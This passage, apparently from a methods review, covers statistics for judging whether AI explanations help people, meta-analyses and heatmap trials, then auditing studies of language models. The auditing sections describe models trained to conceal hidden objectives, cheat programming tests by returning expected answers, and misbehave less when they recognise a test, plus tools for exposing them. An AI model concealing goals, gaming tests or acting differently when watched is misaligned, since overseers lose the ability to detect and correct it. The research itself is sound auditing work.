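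Studies also need more people to compare subgroups than to measure an average effect. If half the participants are novices and half are experts, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' effects is twice that of the overall effect. In the heatmap study with 400 doctors, it would be about 0.027 instead of 0.0135. The study would have 80% power only if the heatmap's effect differed between novices and experts by 0.076 or more. Detecting a difference half that size, which is the smallest average effect the study could detect with the same power, would take four times as many doctors.

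Researchers should test that difference directly. A significant gain among novices and a non-significant one among experts doesn't show that the groups differ, because the two estimates may be almost the same. Researchers should also define the groups by something they measured before showing the explanation. Palod and colleagues report that people who found a reasoning trace helpful judged answers less accurately (55.8%) than people who did not (66.7%). But the trace influenced those ratings, and a trace that leads to a wrong answer may be harder to follow and easier to reject. If researchers find an effect by searching through subgroups, they should treat it as a hypothesis for a new study that recruits enough people from each group.

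### From the observed pattern to the next test

The same pattern can have different causes, and several causes can occur together. The table gives the most likely cause of each pattern and a test that could confirm it. It is best to check first that participants understood the task, because misunderstanding can produce any of the other patterns.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
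| Participants answer questions about the scoring or the choices wrongly | They misunderstood the task | Rewrite the instructions and repeat the comparison with people who pass a comprehension check |
| Their stated base rate is far from the true one | Wrong prior | Tell every group the base rate |
| Few people open the explanation, or most miss an instruction hidden in it | They don't read it | Require a random half to answer a question about it before deciding |
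| People open it but can't say what it shows | They can't extract the information | Compare it with a simpler display, or train a random half to read it |
| They describe it correctly, but their probabilities hardly move | Faulty updating, or they already knew what it says | Show a random half the probability that follows from it |
| Their probabilities improve, but their actions don't | Poor choice of action | Show a random half the best action for the probability they reported |
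| They follow the model more, whether it is right or wrong | The explanation persuades without helping them spot errors | Compare it with a placebo and with an explanation they can check |
| Confidence rises, but answers stay the same | The explanation reassures people about choices they have already made | Show it to a random half before they commit to an answer |
| Novices seem to gain and experts to lose | Opposite effects, or chance | Preregister the difference and recruit enough of both groups |

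## Weighing one study against the others

A single trial of the medical heatmap tests one explanation on one group of doctors, so a hospital would want to know what other experiments have found before acting on it. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Three recent meta-analyses reached different conclusions about explanations, but they can all be correct because they made different comparisons. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found a small benefit. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found no significant role for explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations.

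### What each review compares

Experiments use different scores, so all three reviews convert results to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. In the heatmap trial, the gain was 0.02 and doctors' scores had a standard deviation of 0.135, so g is about 0.15. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

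Each effect size measures one such comparison. The 2024 review has 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, because many experiments tested several displays or measured several outcomes.

| Review | Comparison | Sample | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | Explained AI against no help | 4,589 people | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Haag | Explained AI against unexplained AI | 7,706 people | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
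| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI against people alone | 370 effect sizes | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI against the better of people alone and AI alone | 370 effect sizes | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with generative AI against people alone | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with generative AI against the better of people alone and AI alone | 171 effect sizes | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

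Only the second row isolates the effect of explanations, because every experiment in it had a prediction-only control. Quoting 0.52 as the benefit of explanations would credit them with help that came mostly from the prediction.

A larger g doesn't always mean a larger gain in accuracy. If the heatmap raises accuracy by two percentage points, g is about 0.09 when each doctor makes 5 diagnoses, 0.15 when each makes 20, and 0.20 when each makes 200, because each doctor's score is less noisy on a longer test.

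### The gain over unexplained AI

Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In all of them, people made decisions that were either right or wrong, and each person used only one kind of display. The explanations were feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples.

The average gain over unexplained AI, 0.09, would correspond to about 1.2 percentage points in the heatmap trial, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.2. The hospital needed a gain of 3 points to justify the doctors' time, so an explanation with the average effect would not be worth using there.

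Even the overall average gain of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study with a standard tool for judging the risk of bias in randomised trials. Common problems were failing to describe how participants were assigned to groups and removing participants after assignment. The average gain over unexplained AI was 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk, and the differences were statistically significant (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

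Haag rated only four studies as high risk, and the gap between 0.05 and 0.11 could easily be due to chance. The pattern also reversed in the comparison with no help, where low-risk studies showed the larger gains. Still, the pattern is a good reason to be sceptical when a study with weak methods reports a large benefit.

Haag also concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance, but the data are too imprecise to support this. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples (interval −0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactuals (interval −0.26 to 0.21). With intervals this wide, one type could be better than another by more than the overall average effect.

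### Why comparing different studies does not isolate the explanation

For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. They did not require a group that saw predictions without explanations. To assess explanations, they compared results from experiments whose AI gave explanations with results from those whose AI didn't.

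The supplement in the preprint of *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) gives people's average gain over working alone as 0.62 across 142 effect sizes with explanations and 0.65 across 228 without. If these two averages were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.20 to 0.14. That interval includes both zero and Haag's 0.09, so the two reviews don't contradict each other. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on explanations, but this comparison is too imprecise to support that advice strongly.

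The 2026 review covers only generative AI, and so leaves out experiments in which LIME or SHAP explained a simple predictive model. Gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This contrast has the same weakness as the earlier one. Let P₁ be what AI would add without its explanations in the experiments that included them, P₂ what AI added in the other experiments, and E the effect of the explanations. The contrast then measures

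(P₁ + E) − P₂ = E + (P₁ − P₂).

Suppose explanations have no effect, but researchers mostly add them to strong models, which improve performance by 0.6 standard deviations. If the models tested without explanations are weaker and improve performance by only 0.4, explanations would appear to add 0.2. Collecting more studies of the same kind would make the p-value smaller without removing this error.

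Several such differences are plausible. In the same review, people gained more when the AI was better than they were at the task (p = 0.007), online crowdworkers gained less than other participants (p < 0.001), and gains varied with the kind of data. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each factor in a separate regression, so the result for explanations is not adjusted for the others. They also did not correct for the number of tests, but that matters less here because a p-value of 0.002 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to 25 tests. They describe these analyses as exploratory and call for controlled experiments.

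AI agents carried out the 2026 review, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* warns that AI tools sometimes omit outcomes or invent figures when extracting data. Vaccaro and colleagues had a second AI, from another developer, check the effect sizes from 30 papers, and it found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. That is reassuring, but up to about a tenth of all the papers could still contain errors that a sample of 30 missed. The result on explanations also depends on whether the agents correctly recorded which systems gave them. This can be hard to decide for generative AI, because a chatbot's answer may already include its reasons.

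Opposite effects can cancel out across studies, as they can within one. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 370 effect sizes from the 2024 review in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. They compared people working with AI to the better of people alone and AI alone, and looked at whether participants got feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after each case. Where the AI gave explanations, g was 0.30 with feedback (95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48) and −0.31 without it (−0.48 to −0.11).

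Feedback could plausibly teach people when to believe an explanation. But only 24 effect sizes had both feedback and explanations, and none of the experiments randomly assigned feedback. The measure also doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. In the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, for example, participants given feedback and AI predictions did better than either people or the AI alone, whether or not they also saw explanations.

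### How much the effect varies

Heterogeneity means the true effect differs from one study to another. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes this and estimates both the average true effect and the variance of true effects across studies, τ². Reviews often report I², the percentage of the variation in observed results that is not due to sampling error. I² doesn't measure how large the differences between true effects are, because it also rises when studies become more precise.

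A prediction interval is easier to use. It estimates where the true effect of a new, similar study would fall:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the average and t is close to 2 when there are many studies. In the 2024 review, the average gain over people working alone was 0.64, with a standard error of about 0.053 and τ² of 0.40. The prediction interval therefore runs from −0.62 to 1.90, although the confidence interval for the average is only 0.53 to 0.74. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, about one in six is negative, meaning that people do worse with AI than alone.

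Haag reports an I² of 50% across 68 comparisons of explained with unexplained AI. If those comparisons were all equally precise, the published figures would imply a τ² of about 0.048 and a prediction interval from −0.35 to 0.53. In the heatmap trial, that interval would correspond to anything from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 7. Even if an equivalence test showed that the average effect was too small to matter, a particular hospital could still see a worthwhile benefit or real harm.

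Five comparisons accounted for much of this variation. When Haag removed them, I² fell to 15%, while the average barely changed, at 0.10. This makes the average more trustworthy, but the five still matter because they may come from settings where explanations help or harm much more than usual. A researcher choosing an explanation would want to know what was different about them.

### Publication bias

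Publication bias arises when studies with significant or welcome results are more likely to be published. It inflates the published effects of small studies most. With 50 people per group, the standard error of g is about 0.2, so a result has to reach about 0.4 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.09, every significant positive result from such a study is more than four times the true effect.

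Reviewers look for publication bias with a funnel plot, which sets each study's effect against its standard error. Without bias, small studies should scatter evenly around the average. If small studies with weak results are missing, the plot is lopsided. Egger's test fits a line to see whether effects grow with the standard error.

In the 2024 review, the line relating gains over people working alone to standard error had a slope of 1.96 (p = 0.002), so a study with a standard error of 0.3 tended to report an effect about 0.2 larger than one with a standard error of 0.2. The 2026 review found a similar asymmetry (p < 0.001), though a method for estimating how many studies are missing estimated that none were. Small studies may also have larger effects for reasons other than missing null results, such as closer supervision of participants. Still, the averages of 0.64 and 0.53 could be too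 high, and the 2026 review excluded preprints and theses, which might contain some of the missing null results.

Haag found no significant asymmetry and concluded that selective publication is unlikely to have biased the results. But in the comparison of explained with unexplained AI, the slope of effect size against standard error was 0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 1.07. At the upper limit, a study with a standard error of 0.2 would overstate the effect by about 0.21, more than twice the average gain. The test therefore can't rule out that publication bias produced the whole gain.

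### Why counting significant results misleads

A common way to summarise conflicting studies is to count how many found a significant benefit and how many didn't. This fails when effects are small. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* had a planned sample of 50 people per group, enough to detect a medium effect. If the true effect were 0.09, only about 7% of studies that size would find a significant difference. Out of 100 such studies, about 93 would report a null result, and one of the 7 significant results would probably point the wrong way. Someone counting them would conclude that explanations do nothing, although the true effect was the same in every study.

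A single study would need about 1,940 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. A meta-analysis of 40 studies with 50 people per group has about the same chance, because it uses the size of every estimate and not just whether each was significant at the 0.05 level.

Counting studies can also make explanations look more helpful than they are. If null results stay unpublished, a reader finds a handful of significant studies, nearly all reporting large gains. In either case, it is better to compare the estimates and their confidence intervals to see whether they are compatible.

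### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

Some experiments have found benefits much larger than average. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested heatmaps on professionals doing realistic work. Both experiments included a control condition that showed the AI's predictions without heatmaps.

In the first experiment, workers at a Siemens factory inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking where the defect might be. In the second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentages of faulty and healthy cases judged correctly.

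| | AI score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factory workers** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| **Radiologists** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
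| Followed the AI when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% | |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 57.7% | 50.8% | |

Senoner and colleagues report that the heatmap cut factory workers' median error rate fivefold. The average fell about threefold, from 11.4% to 3.7%. That drop of 7.7 percentage points has a 95% interval from about 3 to 12. The workers were no slower with the heatmap.

This is good evidence that the heatmap helped, with some limits. The analysis covers 48 workers, after the researchers excluded 6 for running out of time and 2 for approving every board. They planned these exclusions in advance, and including those workers did not change the conclusion. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI made only five mistakes on the 200 boards, so the evidence that heatmaps help people catch its errors comes from those five boards.

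Senoner and colleagues expected experts to benefit by comparing the explanation with their own knowledge. But when they repeated the task with online workers who had no such knowledge, the heatmap still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. The heatmap more likely helped by showing people where to look, so they could check that spot against the picture of a faultless board.

The radiologists, by contrast, found the same share of lesions with and without the heatmap, so their whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. Judging from the figures, they correctly cleared about 77% of healthy X-rays with the heatmap and 68% without it. With the heatmap, they followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and it was right on 45 of the 50 images. Greater trust alone could therefore explain the gain, as with the hotel reviews, and the study had no placebo heatmap to rule this out.

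The factory result corresponds to a g of about 1.0 and the radiology result to about 0.5, compared with Haag's average of 0.09. Very large results usually contain some luck, so a repeat would probably find less. If nothing set these experiments apart from the ones Haag pooled, the best estimate of each true effect would be

average + w × (observed − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²).

Here SE is the standard error of the single study. With the rough τ² of 0.048, w is about 0.34 for the factory and 0.57 for the radiologists. The adjusted effects are about 0.40 and 0.32, or about 3 percentage points each. The factory estimate is probably too low, because the online workers' gain supports a figure nearer to the original 7.7 points. The radiology result has no such replication.

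### Language-model explanations for law-school questions

The largest gain comes from the experiment with law-school admission questions in *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), where explanations written by a language model raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. With 20 people per group, and answers from the same person as correlated as in the heatmap trial, the 95% interval for the 24-point gain would run from roughly 13 to 35 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

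ChatGPT-5 produced both the predictions and the explanations, so the gain did not come from a stronger model writing explanations that contained better answers than the predictions. But the researchers asked it for one or two sentences about each of the four possible answers, while the control group saw only the answer it chose. People may have benefited from reading an assessment of every option rather than from learning why the model preferred one. Another group that saw a comment on only the chosen answer would help to separate these possibilities.

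The researchers selected the questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them, but this hardly affects the average gain. The gain was about 27 points on the questions the AI got right and 20 on the others. With the same gains, an AI that was right 90% of the time would have produced an overall gain of 26 points.

Cohen and colleagues also gave visual puzzles to 100 other people, in groups of 20. Their accuracy was 53.5% with predictions only, 57.0% with language-model explanations, 55.0% with heatmaps and 60.5% with the probabilities the model gave to each answer. These differences are hard to interpret because the groups saw different puzzles, which the researchers chose to keep the AI's accuracy at 60% in every group.

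The researchers suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. However, a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, explained the visual puzzles, and for some of them the researchers had to tell it how many shapes there were. The weaker result on visual puzzles could therefore be due to the model rather than the kind of problem. A fairer test would use one model to explain both kinds, after checking that it is equally accurate on each.

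## When the user is auditing a language model

In an audit, the user judges the model itself, whereas the user in a medical or factory study judges a patient or a circuit board with a model's help. The auditor may want to know whether a language model flatters people, favours one country or cheats on programming tests. The explanation is information about the model's internals, and the decision is which fault to report.

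### The auditing game

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's faults, so researchers can't score an audit of one. Instead, they create a fault by training a model to have a hidden behaviour. An investigator who doesn't know what the behaviour is then tries to find it.

Much of this work follows *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

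Researchers who run such games want to know which tools help. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its internals. A tool's uplift is the auditor's success rate with the tool minus the same auditor's rate without it. Uplift is the behavioral value of the tool's output when the user is an auditor. The condition without the tool needs to include black-box access, because an auditor who can read a model's internals can almost certainly also prompt it, as *How to train your model organism* (2026) points out.

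The best-known white-box tool is the sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations, which mean little individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite such a list, h, as a sum:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

The constant b and the directions d are the same for every token, and nearly all the amounts a are zero for any one token. Each direction is a feature. Another language model usually reads texts in which a feature is strongly active and writes a label for it, such as "criticism of government regulation". The auditor sees the labels of the most active features.

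Four human teams are too few to measure uplift, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Later researchers therefore replaced the human investigators with AI agents, which can repeat the game as often as needed.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each to have one of 14 behaviours and conceal it. Some behaviours, like flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others, like a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only when the right topic comes up. Each behaviour had four versions, which combined two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of teaching concealment. The researchers taught the behaviour with either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. To teach concealment, they trained the model on replies with any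 admissions of the behaviour removed. In the stronger version, they also penalised the original admissions.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model, and in all but one condition it had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if a language model judged that any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran every condition 16 times on each audited model.

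| Added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with automated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with automated prompts | 51.6% |
| One of these three tools, without automated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, it continues a reply whose opening words the investigator has chosen. All three can bring out material from training that the model conceals in normal replies. In the automated versions, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the responses. Petri is a separate auditing program that runs the model through prepared scenarios.

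Two of the five white-box tools were forms of steering. Honesty steering adds a direction associated with honest answers to the model's activations, and the other form pushes the model towards the replies that prefilling produces. The remaining tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which converts activations from a middle layer into predicted words) and activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations).

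How much these five white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, average success rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with the tools. For models trained on conversations with the same concealment training, it was about 34% with or without them. With the stronger concealment training, the tools reduced success by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained models. These changes average out to almost zero, in large part because honesty steering lowered the average. The other four tools were on average about 3 points better than chat alone.

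Results from the best black-box tool, automated text completion, also depended on how the model was trained. The tool found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, presumably because it led them to reproduce text like those documents. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations with strong concealment, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

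Small differences between tools mean little here, despite the many runs, because there are only 14 behaviours and each tool's effect varies widely between them. Petri's transcripts increased the number of runs in which the agent identified excessive deference to users from 17 to 41 of 64, but reduced the number in which it identified a concern for animal welfare from 60 to 37. If a tool's effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across behaviours, the standard error of its average effect is 20/√14, or about 5 points. *How to train your model organism* found similar variation in medical models with planted biases. All three of its white-box tools helped an agent discover a racial bias, but steering reduced the recovery of an age bias by 0.21.

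Even the large advantage of automated prompts may come partly from the investigator seeing more of the model's output. Only the investigator's own writing counted towards its 25,000-token limit, so a single call could give it 100 responses while using almost none of that limit. A comparison with equal numbers of responses would show how much of the advantage this explains.

Sparse autoencoders had one clear success, on a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with sparse autoencoder features, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with automated prefilling. However, the researchers had used this behaviour and five others to tune their tools. All 12 models used for tuning had the weaker concealment training, which may partly explain why white-box tools did better on such models.

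### Why a good tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigating agent. In one test, a language model read a tool's output and immediately guessed the behaviour. In another, a model that already knew the behaviour judged whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Tools that did well on these tests did not always help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. They found three reasons for the gap, similar to the reasons people fail to benefit from explanations.

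In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. The agent with this tool succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that automated text completion reliably revealed.

Tools could also distract the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model roughly a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of these runs it used some of its questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

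Finally, the agent could see relevant evidence without thinking of the right explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Its features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. A judge who already knows about the cheating can recognise this clue, so a test that uses such a judge overstates how much the clue would help an investigator.

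Researchers could examine this last problem by giving the agent a list of possible behaviours in a random half of the runs. If features helped only when the agent had the list, it could apparently weigh the evidence but not come up with the hypothesis. A more capable agent might also do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as agents improve.

### The toxicity audit

The audit by Guo and colleagues has only two possible answers, so we can calculate how much the features could contribute. The researchers trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test text, they picked one of the two models at random and had it write a continuation. The auditor saw the text, the continuation and the labels of up to five features, then decided whether the model had been trained on toxic comments, and was scored on accuracy.

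| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The features' theoretic value rose up to the third feature and then levelled off. An ideal auditor with three features could gain only about 4% of the total theoretic value by also reading the text and continuation. The actual auditor kept improving up to five features but remained well below the benchmark. Guo and colleagues conclude that it was extracting only part of the available information.

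This auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, so the result is weak evidence about people, who might find five labels easier to combine or might ignore them. The instructions gave Qwen the role of a security analyst only when it saw features, and the gains in the table may partly reflect that small difference. The rise between one feature and five can't be due to the instructions, because those conditions shared the same wording.

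Qwen's instructions also left out information that researchers are supposed to give participants, namely that about half the continuations came from the model trained on toxic comments and how Qwen's answers would be scored. Qwen was asked whether the model was "toxic/harmful", which is not the same as asking what that model was trained on. Better instructions might have brought Qwen closer to the benchmark without changing the features. A placebo condition with five random features would show whether a longer list alone changes Qwen's answers.

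### What internals can add to inputs and outputs

The earlier proof that explanations are redundant for an ideal decision-maker assumes that anyone who knows the input and output could work out the explanation. In the toxicity audit, this assumption fails because the auditor doesn't know which model wrote the continuation.

Suppose an auditor must identify which of 100 models were trained on toxic text, and 50 of them were. The auditor gives every model the same harmless prompt, and they all reply in the same words. Even an ideal auditor who sees only the prompt and reply can classify just 50 models correctly. Now suppose a feature for insults is active in 40 of the 50 toxic-trained models and in 10 of the others. An auditor who sees whether the feature is active can classify 80 correctly. The proof requires the explanation to have the same probability, given the input and output, in both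 states. Here, the probability that the feature is active is 0.8 for the toxic-trained models and 0.2 for the others.

The benchmark for such an audit therefore has to include the model's internals. If W is everything the auditor could read from them, the benchmark is R(X, Ŷ, W), which can be higher than R(X, Ŷ). Hullman uses the toxicity audit as an example but writes that an explanation can at best help extract information already implicit in the model's inputs and outputs. That isn't necessarily true when the auditor sees only one text and its continuation.

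Guo and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their calculation because they cluster cases by explanation first. Their benchmark for the case features therefore includes information from the explanations. It is a reasonable upper limit on the performance of an auditor who sees the features, but it doesn't show how well an auditor could do with only the text and continuation.

Asking the model more questions narrows the gap between black-box and white-box access. An auditor who could try every possible input would know everything about how the model behaves, so studying its internals could only save time on questions about behaviour. Internals might still help answer questions that behaviour can't settle, such as which of two training sets a model learned from if both would have led to the same behaviour.

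Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, derive a limit on this extra value when the task is to predict a model's answer Y to a new input X. Let D be the record of earlier questions and answers, V the model's own explanation of its answers, and W the output of a white-box tool. Adding W can raise the best possible accuracy by at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that W provides about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. If I is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the gain can't exceed 0.10. If W only repeats what the record shows, I is zero and even a perfect auditor gains nothing.

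### Weak tools and strong alternatives

A tool may give an auditor no uplift because it is uninformative or because the black-box evidence is already good enough. Zhong and colleagues separated these cases by controlling what models disclosed about themselves. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to make yes/no decisions such as whether to buy a car. Each copy followed a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. A third learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to explain them falsely, and the rest did not learn to explain them.

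An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted the model's other decisions. In some conditions, it also saw extra information about the ten. The most successful tool was relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact contributed to a decision. The table gives the agent's accuracy, except in the last row, which is for a simple program that knew the general form of the rules and saw only the ten decisions.

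| Seen in addition to ten decisions | No explanation learned | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Simple program, no extra information | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool, so an auditor who already had those explanations would have had much less to gain from examining the models' internals. In the other two groups, relevance patching added about 4 or 5 percentage points.

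The sparse autoencoder features failed for a different reason. Zhong and colleagues checked directly whether each tool's scores distinguished facts in the hidden rule from irrelevant ones. The sparse autoencoder scores did no better than chance, so a more skilful agent would probably not have helped. The features mostly did not reflect what the model did with the facts.

The simple program nearly matched relevance patching on models with false explanations, without any access to internals, so some of the tool's benefit may have come from making up for the agent's poor use of the ten decisions. But relevance patching also helped the agent identify which facts mattered. On models that had learned no explanation, the agent scored 78% with the tool and 62% without it on a combined measure of how many relevant facts it found and how many irrelevant ones it avoided. The program scored 68%.

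### Predicting behaviour nobody implanted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested white-box tools on behaviours that had not been deliberately trained into a model in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). They ran models on prompts taken mostly from real conversations and had an AI agent look for unexpected responses. The agent then edited the prompts to find out what caused those responses. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers returned by a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the two parameters a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

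The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was no more than 15 points. Another AI, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could make up to five calls to a white-box tool but could not run the edit.

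The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary sentences. The scores below are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance, for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
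| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The null results with Claude are fairly informative. If the claims were independent, the 95% interval for a difference between two of its scores would extend no more than about 0.03 either way. The actual interval should be narrower because every condition used the same claims, though having several claims about one behaviour widens it somewhat. The researchers also varied the number of tool calls and the amount of output, and had another model spend a night improving the prompts, but the tools still didn't help.

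The interpretability tools did affect the predictor's judgments. In one case, Gemma had to choose a channel on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and copied the name "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. The predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and lowered its probability for a true claim from 0.56 to 0.32.

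Across all claims, the natural-language autoencoder made Claude more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Claude's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, a net loss of about 2 percentage points.

The tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints of a connection appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the prediction made from the conversation alone improved the AUC by only 0.001. The hints had almost no complementary value because nearly all the information in them was already available from the conversation.

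*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, also concludes that tools such as activation oracles give investigating agents no clear gains. It cites work led by Adam Karvonen for this conclusion, so the review is probably not separate evidence.

### Whether uplift carries over to natural behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that implanted behaviours are easier for tools that read activations to detect. Narrow training can leave traces of a topic that the prompt never mentions. For example, an auditor can find a secret word a model has learned to conceal by looking for concepts that are active before it replies but absent from the conversation. In the randomNum example, the cause was already in the prompt. The auditor had to know which part mattered, and the tools rarely revealed that.

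This is plausible, but comparing the studies doesn't establish it, because their tasks also differ. In AuditBench, an agent has to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas Karvonen and colleagues describe the behaviour and ask what would change it. A tool could be good for the first task and useless for the second, whether or not anybody implanted the behaviour. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving predictors claims about both implanted and natural behaviours in the same models.

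Karvonen and colleagues argue that finding hypotheses is less of an obstacle when the behaviour is known. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. However, there were only four cases, and the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions. The test also doesn't cover the problem in AuditBench, where the agent has to work out what the behaviour is.

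Internals have helped with a natural behaviour in at least one case. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The measured rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out changing a model's internals like this because it would come too close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict. Their null result therefore applies to tools that only read activations.

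### The debate over concrete tasks

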